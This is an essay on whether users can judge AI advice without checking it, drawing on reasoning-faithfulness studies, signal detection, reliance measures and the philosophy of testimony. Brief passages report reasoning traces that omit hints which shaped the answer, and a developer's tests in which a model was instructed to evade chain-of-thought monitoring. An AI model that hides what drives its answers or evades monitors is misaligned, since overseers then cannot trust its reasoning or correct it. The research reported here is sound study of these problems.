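# Can people tell trustworthy AI advice from untrustworthy advice without inspecting it?

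## Telling good advice from bad without inspecting it

People take advice from AI systems on medicines, contracts, tax and many other subjects they are not equipped to judge. When they cannot check the reasoning behind an answer, they rely on cues, which are signs of reliability they can notice without checking it. These include the manner of the reply, the confidence it expresses, the system's past record, whether other sources agree, and whether an outside body has vetted the system. Researchers, mostly in psychology and human-computer interaction, study how well such cues help people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

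Suppose a patient on a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take an over-the-counter painkiller for a sore knee. The chatbot says yes, at a low dose for a few days, and explains in two sentences how the liver breaks the drugs down. To inspect that answer, the patient would need some knowledge of pharmacology or help from a pharmacist. Without either, a wrong explanation would look much the same to the patient as a correct one.

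Chatbot replies often contain little to inspect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges, from two collections of real chatbot conversations, in which a user responded to something checkable. The chatbot invoked research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of these exchanges and gave a web address in 1.33%. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% and otherwise carried on. The logs do not capture checks made outside the chat, such as opening another tab or ringing a pharmacist, so the true rate of checking may well be higher.

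### Displayed reasoning

Many current systems write out reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before the final answer, and show users either the steps or a summary of them. Reading them may not help users judge the advice, because the steps shown may not be what produced the answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. They then take the cases where the hint changed the answer and count how often the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 498 multiple-choice questions. The reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier work that Young cites had found rates of 25% for Claude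 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025. In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in roughly 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the answer text, which is the part most people read. All these rates depend on the scoring method. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A complete reasoning trace can still mislead readers about which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took solutions to maths problems by small Qwen models, restarted the model 50 times from each step, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. Two steps in one solution had almost the same wording, and both introduced a check for a mistake, but one left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. When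 other language models were asked to pick out the important steps, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the attainable score. The experiment did not test whether people could identify these steps.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people judge reasoning in six formats, some of it containing a planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step text and more often reported nonexistent errors in the formats they preferred. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust followed their agreement with the answer even when the reasoning shown was flawed, and omissions were the hardest flaws to detect. The patient may therefore fail to notice that a chain of reasoning never mentions kidney disease,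 because it contains no false sentence to catch.

Even developers, who can read the full text of a model's reasoning and run automated monitors over it, report trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The overview also states that auditing needs methods beyond reading the chain of thought. For the user at home, displayed reasoning is best treated as another cue that may or may not accompany correct answers.

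### Trust and reliance

A patient can trust a chatbot without relying on its advice, or rely on the advice without fully trusting the chatbot. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting advice or acting on it. With no pharmacy open at midnight, a patient in pain may take a pill on the advice of a chatbot they half distrust, while another who thinks highly of the chatbot may still ring the doctor.

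In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Surveys in which users say they are wary of chatbots are therefore weak evidence of what they do with the answers.

Philosophers tend to mean more by trust than reliance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Annette Baier held that to trust someone is to count on their goodwill, while Katherine Hawley replaces goodwill with a commitment by the trusted person. On Hawley's account, a shelf that gives way under a vase warrants disappointment but not a sense of betrayal, because people can only rely on a shelf. Whether people can trust a chatbot in this fuller sense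 or only rely on it is disputed. Paul Faulkner's notion of predictive trust requires only reliance and a belief that the other will come through. It applies to chatbots however that dispute is resolved, and it is close to what most experiments measure.

Philosophers also separate trusting someone in general from trusting them with a particular task. Someone may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. With AI advice, it helps to also separate trusting a system with a task from trusting a single answer. A patient who picks the chatbot with the better record on medical questions will get more right answers, even without being able to spot the wrong ones. But that record applies equally to every answer the chatbot gives, so it doesn't help the patient tell which ones are wrong. A hospital's endorsement helps the patient choose a chatbot, while a hedge attached to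 a particular claim might help them decide whether to trust that claim. People who are good at choosing a system may still be very bad at judging which of its answers to trust.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a user accepts 80 of them at random. On average, 64 of the accepted answers will be right and 16 wrong. Calibration is the match between a level of confidence or trust and the actual rate of correct answers. This user's trust is well calibrated, because the user accepts 80% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time. But it doesn't help the user, because the accepted answers are 80% accurate on average, the same as if the user had accepted all 100 or a random ten.

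A second user also accepts 80 answers, but 72 of these are right and 8 are wrong, an accuracy of 90%. This user has discrimination, the ability to accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Discriminating trust, which a user would withdraw if the available signs showed the adviser or the answer to be unreliable, requires some of this ability. A well-chosen overall level of trust cannot replace it.

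Calibrated trust is the goal in much of the literature on AI advice. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, use an older model by Lee and See, in which calibrated trust matches what the system can do, overtrust exceeds it, and undertrust falls short of it. In their survey of 192 people, 11% said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. One respondent described trusting an answer fully when a mistake would not matter and rather less when it would. Adjusting trust this way is sensible, but it changes how readily someone accepts answers in general and leaves open whether they can tell which ones are wrong.

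Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, keeps these two things apart. The hit rate is the share of right answers that the user accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. The second user has a hit rate of 72/80, or 0.9, and a false-alarm rate of 8/20, or 0.4. The user who accepts at random has 0.8 for both. The measure of discrimination, d-prime, is the distance between the two rates on the scale of a bell curve:

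d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it. For the second user, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25, so d-prime is about 1.53. For the random user, it is zero. Someone who simply becomes more trusting accepts more of both good and bad advice, and their d-prime may not change. A rise in the acceptance of good advice therefore means little unless we also know how the acceptance of bad advice changed.

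Actual users can do far worse than 1.53. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They expected participants to know enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a small payment for each correct judgement. The table gives the paper's reported rates and the d-prime calculated from them.

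| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers regardless of correctness, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell right from wrong. Their data support a more favorable view of the traces. Participants who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their d-prime, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, matched that of participants who saw the two-sided explanation. The conclusion about traces better describes the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right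 and wrong answers. With 25 people per condition, the study is too small to rank the explanations against each other. It shows more clearly that accuracy was low, since even in the best conditions people judged only 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants were more likely to accept an answer when they rated its trace helpful than when they rated it unhelpful (86.7% versus 35.6%), but less likely to judge the answer correctly (55.8% versus 66.7%).

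### How far a cue should move a user

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, has a convenient form for this purpose:

odds that the answer is right, given the cue = odds beforehand × (probability of the cue if right ÷ probability of the cue if wrong)

The odds beforehand come from the system's general accuracy. A system that is right 80 times in 100 starts at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the cue changes those odds for a particular answer. The second user's cue might be an overall impression that an answer is sound, which arises for 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The ratio is then 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, which matches the count above. When the impression is missing, the ratio is 0.1/0.6 and the odds fall to 2 to 3, so an answer that this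 user rejects still has a 40% chance of being right.

A cue's value depends on how often it accompanies correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but people easily consider only the correct answers. If 95% of a chatbot's correct answers and 95% of its incorrect answers are in fluent, orderly prose, the ratio is 1 and the user learns nothing from the fluency about whether an answer is correct. Only experiments can establish the ratio for cues such as confident wording or a good record. Multiplying the ratios for several cues is valid only if the cues vary independently of one another among correct answers and among incorrect ones, and some cues, such as a polished style and a confident tone, may well tend to occur together.

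The rule also connects the choice of system to the choice among its answers. Picking a better system improves the odds beforehand for every answer, while the ratio depends on how well a person reads cues. How much it helps to read cues well depends heavily on the odds beforehand.

### When the skill pays

Suppose the second user gets 1,000 answers and, as before, rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. They replace each rejected answer with their own, which is right 60% of the time. The user has the same skill in both rows of the table below but uses a different system in each.

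| System's error rate | Right if the user accepts everything | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 72 | 32 | 840 |
| 2% | 980 | 7 | 39 | 948 |

With the weaker system, the user rejects 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones, and ends up with 40 more correct answers than if they had accepted everything. With the stronger system, the user rejects 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones, and ends up with 32 fewer. So even a user with a d-prime of 1.53, well above any in the exam study, would have done better to accept everything from the stronger system.

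The reason is that the AI's error rate determines how many of the rejected answers are right. At a 20% error rate, 40% of them are right, so replacing them with the user's own answers, which are right 60% of the time, improves accuracy. At a 2% error rate, 89% of the rejected answers are right, so replacing them lowers accuracy. At a 10% error rate, the rejected answers are right 60% of the time, the same as the user's own, so replacing them makes no difference on average.

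A user who rejected fewer answers would lose less. If the user's impressions of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the usual assumption behind d-prime, one can calculate the best threshold for rejecting an answer. At a 20% error rate, that threshold gains the user about 41 correct answers per thousand, so the user in the example is already close to the optimum. At a 2% error rate, it gains about a third of one answer per thousand. This level of discrimination therefore adds almost nothing when the system is that accurate and the only alternative to its answer is the user's own.

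If the user looks up the rejected answers in a reliable source instead of guessing at replacements, no right answer is lost. The final count of right answers becomes 920 with the weaker system and 992 with the stronger. Finding each error takes more effort as systems improve. The user makes 200 checks to find 120 errors with the weaker system, and 110 checks to find 12 with the stronger. So if the patient feels uneasy about the chatbot's reply, that is a reason to ring the pharmacist rather than follow a hunch about painkillers.

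The example simplifies in two ways. It treats all mistakes as equally bad, but missing a drug interaction can be far worse than needlessly going without a painkiller. At the 2% error rate, overriding the system would be better on balance if correcting a wrong answer did more than about five and a half times as much good as replacing a right answer with a wrong one did harm. The example also assumes that the user is right 60% of the time whether or not the system is. Questions the system gets wrong are probably harder than average for people too, in which case the gains in the table are too high.

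### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. About ten of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) measured it by counting how often people accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejected right advice (under-reliance). These counts don't show whether the advice influenced people, who often agree with the system before seeing its advice. Suppose a user working alone is right 60% of the time, the system is right 80% of the time, and the two are independent. Both are then right from the start in 480 of 1,000 cases. Counting accepted advice treats all 480 as good reliance, though the advice may have played no part.

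Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) by means of a two-part measure. Participants first answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Only cases in which either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both, enter the count. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, reliance cannot be inferred when the person and the system agreed to begin with. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas, which in words come to this:

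- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

RAIR and RSR are closely related to the signal-detection rates. RAIR is a hit rate and RSR is one minus a false-alarm rate, both restricted to cases where the advice could have made a difference. The second user scores 90% on RAIR and 60% on RSR if their acceptance of advice does not depend on their own first answer. The user who accepts 80% of the advice at random scores 80% on RAIR and 20% on RSR. Someone who always follows the system scores 100% and 0%, and someone who always ignores it scores 0% and 100%.

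Overall appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at overriding wrong advice, so it helps to keep its two parts separate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

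The measure requires everyone to have an answer of their own before the advice arrives. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. But the patient with the sore knee has no first answer, and many people who consult a chatbot must be in the same position. The plain hit rate and false-alarm rate, as used in the exam study, suit their situation better.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a deeper objection to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out right. They point to a contradiction in published results. When a person and an AI system together do better than the person alone but worse than the system alone, the person apparently should have followed the system more. Yet researchers who sort the errors in such experiments find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong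 advice, which suggests that the person should have followed the system less.

Their way out is to define reliance simply as the probability of following the system when it and the person disagree, and then to split the person's shortfall into two parts. They calculate the score of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. Next they calculate that decision-maker's score when forced to follow the system exactly as often as the real person did. The gap between the two is reliance loss, the cost of following the system too often or too seldom overall. Whatever gap remains between the second score and the real person's is discrimination loss, the cost of following it in the wrong cases. (They express both as fractions of the most that combining person and system could add.)

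For the system with the 2% error rate, and assuming yes-or-no questions, most of the loss is reliance loss. User and system disagree on 404 of the 1,000 answers, and the user sides with their own view in about 46 of those. Overriding the system would have helped in only 12 of the 404. A perfect judge of cases who also had to override 46 times would get about 958 answers right, compared with 992 if free to override just the 12. The user got 948. So about 34 of the 44 lost answers are reliance loss and about 10 are discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues would use a less than perfect judge, limited to the information actually available, which would reduce the totals. Still, such a user would fairly clearly gain more from learning that the system errs one time in fifty than from practice at spotting its errors.

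## What discriminating trust requires

Counting accepted and rejected answers shows how well users discriminate, but not what they have to do to discriminate well. Philosophers have studied the human version of this problem, asking when a listener may believe a speaker without being able to check what they say. They use the word "testimony" for any serious assertion meant to inform, including a stranger's answer about the time. Elizabeth Fricker (1994) argues in *Against Gullibility* that a listener should always assess a speaker, if only lightly, before believing them.

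### The presumptive right to trust

To conclude that a painkiller is safe because someone said so, a listener needs either evidence about the speaker or a special right to believe her without evidence. Fricker argues against the presumptive right thesis, which gives listeners the right to assume on any occasion, without investigating, that a speaker is trustworthy, unless they are aware of strong evidence to the contrary. Fricker calls this "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

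She finds the main argument for such a right implicit in a 1973 paper by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. It runs as follows:

1. People can gain knowledge from what others tell them, and often do.
2. Listeners generally have no independent way to confirm that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge from others only if they have a right to trust without confirmation.
4. So they have that right.

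Fricker accepts step 1 and denies step 2. In her view, a listener only needs grounds for trusting this speaker on this point, and may draw on everything else they know except that speaker's word. A passenger can believe a bus driver about the next stop without a general proof of human honesty. She thinks step 2 looks true only because people have a different project in mind, which is to show that most of what they have ever learned from others is true without using anything they learned from others. Nobody could do that, because children acquire their language and much of their picture of the world by simply believing adults.

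On this view, the patient with the sore knee may rely on a pharmacist's opinion of the chatbot or a published test of it, but not on the chatbot's own assurance that its medical answers are accurate. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* classes Fricker as a reductionist, but it states a stricter requirement for reductionists: the listener's reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony at all. Chatbot users can meet Fricker's 1994 requirement, but few could meet this one, since most would learn about a test by reading what someone wrote about it.

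Her direct argument against the presumptive right starts from the fact that people lie and make honest mistakes, and on some subjects do so often. If a good share of assertions are false, the mere fact that someone asserted something is a poor reason to believe it. An earlier edition of the same entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), replies that people overestimate how common false testimony is, because they remember the errors and hardly notice the many true reports. That seems right about street directions and sports scores, but it is a weaker reply on subjects where people really are often wrong.

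### Sincerity and competence

Fricker defines trustworthiness for a single utterance. The speaker must be sincere, meaning that they believe what they say, and competent on the point, meaning that if they sincerely asserted it, it would be true.

Fricker uses "were" and "would" in the condition to exclude luck. Suppose a station clerk guesses that the 9:40 is on time, and it is. He meets the plainer condition "if he says it, it is true", and anyone who can see the train pulling in knows that he does, without knowing anything about him. But he is not competent, because he would have said the same if the train had been late. Fricker wants the condition to state a fact about the speaker, so that the evidence the speaker adds stays separate from the evidence the listener already had.

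She admits in her notes that the definition works poorly for truths that could not have been otherwise, such as those of mathematics, because anyone who asserts one automatically meets the condition. Questions about drugs may pose a similar problem, since a drug's effects do not vary from day to day as trains do. For these questions, a more useful test is whether the adviser would have answered similar ones correctly.

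The definition applies to single utterances, so a speaker's general reliability is neither necessary nor always enough. A listener can sometimes tell that a habitual liar is being sincere on this occasion, and someone with a poor memory still knows whether they have a headache. A generally reliable person may be wrong about a subject that is known to be difficult or that they care deeply about.

The competence requirement applies easily to chatbots. Sincerity is harder to apply because it requires a speaker with beliefs. Fricker mentions but sets aside a listener who treats a group of creatures like a barometer, learning which of their sounds go with which states of the world without regarding them as agents. She does not count what this listener learns as testimony, and she doubts that the method would work well with human speech. But people can use a chatbot this way. They then need a dependable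 link between its answers and the facts, and sincerity is not relevant.

### Monitoring

Fricker expects listeners to monitor a speaker for signs of untrustworthiness throughout the exchange, but not to vet every speaker as a security service would. A listener is monitoring if they would register any such signs and respond appropriately.

This condition is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened in other circumstances. A listener who monitors and one who trusts blindly may both believe a stranger's directions, but only the one who monitors would have stopped believing them if the stranger had started contradicting himself. Nobody can tell from a single accepted answer which kind of trust a user had.

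Monitoring can be unconscious. People often cannot name the cues they respond to and may be able to say only that they "didn't like the look of him". Fricker accepts this, provided that listeners can defend their judgement by saying that they can tell about that kind of thing. This defence depends on how well they can actually tell, and they can be wrong about that.

A defender of the presumptive right might say that listeners may trust a speaker without evidence as long as they watch for signs that the speaker is untrustworthy. Fricker answers that this gives up the right, which was a permission to trust without checking, because constantly watching for such signs is hardly different from checking. The listener now always assesses the speaker, and counts them as trustworthy by default if the assessment finds no such signs.

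An experiment can test for monitoring by including wrong answers, as the study with the Indian entrance exam did. But a user who accepts them may have missed signs of error, or there may have been none to notice. Participants in that study who saw a bare answer accepted wrong answers nearly as often as right ones. They may have been alert and found no sign of error. If wrong answers look just like right ones, a user can do all the monitoring Fricker asks for and still be almost unable to tell them apart.

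### What listeners may presume

Fricker says listeners may presume sincerity as long as they stay alert. She argues that few people are expert at pretending, so insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner. She cites no experiments for this, and psychologists who have tested how well people detect lies dispute it.

Honest mistakes are harder to spot from someone's manner, so she lets listeners presume competence only on matters that people nearly always get right. Her examples are familiar objects in view, very recent events such as what the speaker had for breakfast, and basic facts about the speaker, like their name or workplace. On other subjects, the listener needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. If a stranger at a bus stop tells a patient that a painkiller is safe with blood thinners, the patient should not believe it just because the stranger seems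 honest. It would be different if the patient knew the stranger was a pharmacist.

These defaults hold only where the facts support them. A listener may presume sincerity because nearly all utterances that seem sincere are sincere, and competence on everyday matters because people are nearly always right about them. Fricker considers the objection that the defaults are part of what it means to have beliefs, so that nobody could interpret a creature as a speaker without taking it to be mostly honest and mostly right. She replies that such rules apply to an idealised interpretation made with all the evidence, and that even there they allow for a lot of lying and error. They do not permit a listener with little evidence to assume that a given stranger is honest. If the facts were different in some community, the defaults would lapse there, and people might go on talking but would learn much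 less from one another.

Users therefore cannot simply apply the defaults they use with people to chatbots. Someone would first have to show that a chatbot's confident answers are nearly always right on some range of questions, and identify those questions, which may not be the ones people find easy.

For subjects without a default, a listener can use the speaker's record of confirmed accuracy, but Fricker thinks it is better to understand why the speaker says what they say. She alludes to Bertrand Russell's chicken, whose feeder fed it every day and then wrung its neck. The chicken relied on the feeder's excellent record without understanding the feeder's intentions. Most people who use a chatbot have little idea why it gives the answers it does, so its record may be the best evidence they can get.

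### The case for trusting without assessment

The best-known version of the opposing view is Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle. As *Experts* (Goldman 2001) reports it, a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge denies that this entitlement depends on experience, so the listener needs no evidence that speakers are usually right.

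Coady and others are drawn to such principles because nobody has personally checked enough reports to establish that testimony is reliable. The 2006 Stanford entry borrows two examples from Coady, how babies are born and how the blood circulates, which people know without having observed either. Even when checking is possible, it can be awkward. Someone who gets directions from one stranger and immediately asks another in front of the first would expect to give offence.

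Fricker answers that this shows only that a wholesale proof is impossible, which she has already granted. The same Stanford entry gives her some support by listing what ordinary listeners know without thinking about it. Lying rarely benefits the speaker and is riskier than honesty, people have reputations to protect, and speakers seldom assert what their listeners would dismiss as absurd. A listener who believes a stranger therefore has more evidence than the stranger's word. But most of these are facts about people living among other people. A chatbot does not hope for the listener's gratitude, although the company that sells it has a reputation to lose.

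Richard Foley and Linda Zagzebski argue from trust in oneself to trust in others. People cannot avoid relying on their own perception, memory and reasoning, although they have no independent proof that these are reliable. Consistency then seems to require some trust in others who have the same faculties. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, replies that there is no such general requirement. People use their own faculties to learn that particular others are reliable about particular topics, and this depends little on comparing those others with themselves. Even if Zagzebski's argument worked, it would support trust in "virtually all other human beings", and extending that trust to a chatbot would require a further argument.

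As worded, Burge's principle would cover a chatbot's answer as readily as a person's. In practice it might make little difference, because the entitlement to believe gives way to stronger reasons for doubt, and many users already know that chatbots make mistakes on medical questions. Goldman makes a similar point about human speakers: what listeners learn about a speaker makes a large difference to what they should finally believe. Suppose someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a man nearby describing the passing cars. They may have some initial right to believe him, but they lose it if they open their eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Burge's principle and Fricker's demand for assessment still differ over a user who has heard nothing about whether chatbots are reliable. Fricker's demand suits that user better, because the facts that make it safe to believe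 a passer-by about the time don't apply to chatbots.

### Deference and self-governance

In "Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy" (2006), Fricker connects these questions with thinking for oneself. *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy* quotes her description of a supposed ideal, a person who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what they have found out themselves. By that standard, the patient gives up as much independence by asking the pharmacist as by asking the chatbot.

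Fricker's rules for relying on others require much less independence than that. She distinguishes weak deference, accepting what someone says on a topic where one had no firm opinion, from strong deference, giving up a firm opinion in favour of theirs. As Fricker later summarised her 2006 position, a person should defer weakly just when they have empirical grounds to believe that the other is expert on the topic, and strongly just when they have such grounds to believe that the other is more expert than they are. Strong deference is sometimes rationally required. The user who is right 60% of the time, and knows that a system is right 98% of the time, must defer strongly whenever the two disagree and nothing else distinguishes the case.

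These rules allow epistemic self-governance, which means being in charge of what one believes, including whom one relies on and why. A patient who follows a chatbot because they know how it performs on drug interactions has judged for themselves whom to believe, and would revise that judgement if the evidence changed. Someone who follows it out of habit may get the same answers without having made any such judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether grounds like the first patient's are enough for self-governance, but under Fricker's rules it is a mistake to defer without them, even when the advice is good.

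### Goldman's five sources of evidence

A person who knows nothing about a subject will find it hard to justify believing that someone else is an expert in it. Goldman considers a novice facing two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field against which to check what the experts say. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks a novice can do somewhat better, and he examines five sources of evidence.

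**The experts' arguments.** Most of what experts say in support of a view is esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and the novice usually cannot judge how strongly it supports the conclusion either. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is wary of treating speed and smoothness as further evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can be quick and smooth without knowing more. A chatbot can produce a smooth answer to almost any objection within seconds, so its performance in an argument deserves at least the same caution.

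**Agreement from other experts.** Agreement adds evidence only if the people who agree would have been less likely to do so had the claim been false. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. If X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for their agreement is the product of two parts:

(probability that X believes it if true ÷ probability that X believes it if false) × (probability that Y agrees with X if true ÷ probability that Y agrees with X if false)

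Suppose X believes 80% of the true claims in a field and 20% of the false ones. X's belief in a claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by 4, which takes a novice from even odds to a probability of 80%. If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, Y agrees just as often when X is wrong, so the novice should stay at 80%. The same holds if Y follows X only half the time, provided that Y is no more likely to do so when X is right. If Y works independently and is as good as X, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by another 4, and the probability rises to 94%. A colleague who reads X's reasons critically falls between these cases. Such a colleague might agree with 90% of X's true beliefs and 60% of the false ones, which would multiply the odds by 1.5 and raise the probability to 86%.

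The number of experts who agree is therefore a poor guide unless the novice knows how they came to agree. Goldman adds that he would not expect a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. A second chatbot built on the same model as the first may be more like a disciple of the first than an independent colleague.

**Appraisals and credentials.** Degrees, licences and ratings pass on the judgement of people who know the field. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because authorities certify people who have mastered the authorities' own methods and accept the same basic facts. If the authorities are wrong, their certificates are unreliable. He mentions Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, which argued that its practitioners' real expertise was very much in doubt despite their many credentials.

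**Interests and biases.** A novice can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap does not show which reports were wrong, and companies might choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. When two experts disagree, often both have something to gain. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice can hardly detect it and because it makes the experts' agreement look more impressive than it is.

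**Track records** may be the novice's best source of evidence, Goldman thinks. Novices can use them without expert knowledge, he argues, because a claim that only experts can judge at one time may later become one that anyone can check. In 2001, few people could judge the claim that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right shows knowledge that a novice can recognise. The method fails where the truth never becomes plain. If the patient takes the pill and feels fine, they have learned little about the chatbot's advice, because a risky combination of drugs may do no harm on a given occasion.

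Goldman calls his paper exploratory and does not claim to have answered every sceptical worry. His novice also has an easier task than a chatbot user in one respect, because he only has to decide which of two experts deserves more trust, and a small difference between them may be enough. The patient has one answer and must decide whether it is good enough to act on. Even if this chatbot is better than its rivals, its answer may be too uncertain for a decision about blood thinners.

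### A developer's version of the standard

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets a similar standard. It describes the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have, and is used in training them. A passage on epistemic autonomy accepts that people may depend on AI for information they cannot easily verify, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to that reliability. Anthropic wants Claude to help create an environment in which trust in AI is "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted".

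Fricker gives the duty of monitoring to each listener on each occasion, whereas Anthropic describes an "epistemic ecosystem", which leaves room for testers, journalists and professional bodies to find faults that individual users miss. A patient who monitors nothing could still have trust that responds to reliability, if bad results from independent tests would reach them and make them switch. This could protect them from a poor system, but it would not help them spot a good system's occasional mistake. Anthropic is also stating an aim. It acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document's ideals, and publishing those ideals is not evidence that users' trust works this way.

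### Three tests for a cue

Fricker's condition for monitoring has three parts: there are signs to notice, the listener registers them, and the listener responds. Experiments can test each part separately for any cue a chatbot user might rely on.

1. Does the cue vary with reliability? It must accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, or the reverse. Researchers can find this out from a set of marked answers, without any participants.
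2. Can users detect the variation? They need not be able to name the cue, since monitoring can be unconscious, but their impressions must differ when it is present.
3. Do they change what they accept? This requires data on reliance, because people's ratings of their own reliance match their behaviour only moderately well.

A cue can pass some of these tests and fail others. In the entrance exam study, participants who found a reasoning trace helpful were more willing to accept the answer but no better at judging it. A cue that passes the second and third tests but fails the first can leave users worse off than if they had ignored it, because they confidently adjust their trust based on something that is unrelated to the advice's quality or misleading about it.

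Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose a system gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and hedges on 80 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones. A user who rejected every hedged answer would avoid half of the errors. Now suppose the user notices only half of the hedges and acts on only half of those, at the same rates for right and wrong answers. They reject 25 wrong answers and accept the other 175. The hedges are as informative as before, but the user avoids only a quarter of the errors they could have avoided by rejecting every hedged answer.

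The result also depends on what the user is deciding. A published accuracy score can pass the first test when the patient is comparing two chatbots but fail it when they are deciding whether to trust a single reply.

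## Judging the system as one would judge a person

People judge a speaker almost without trying, by listening to the voice and considering what the speaker stands to gain and whether someone in that position would know. They draw on folk psychology, the everyday understanding of beliefs, motives and abilities that people use to explain one another's behaviour. Fricker thinks this is the best guide a listener has. On her account, listeners form a small theory of the speaker to explain why the speaker made this statement on this occasion, and they usually decide whether to believe it based on that explanation. They look for signs of insincerity in the speaker's manner, such as a hesitant voice or a forced smile, and judge competence from what they know about the speaker, such as her training or whether she was close enough to see.

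Such an explanation can show when a speaker's good record is a poor guide. Suppose a colleague has recommended ten restaurants, all of them good, and the eleventh belongs to her brother. Her record favors booking a table, but any explanation of the eleventh recommendation has to take her brother into account, which makes it much weaker evidence that the restaurant is good. A record alone doesn't explain why the pattern should continue, so it can't show when the pattern will break. Fricker says that when the record and the explanation conflict, one should follow the explanation.

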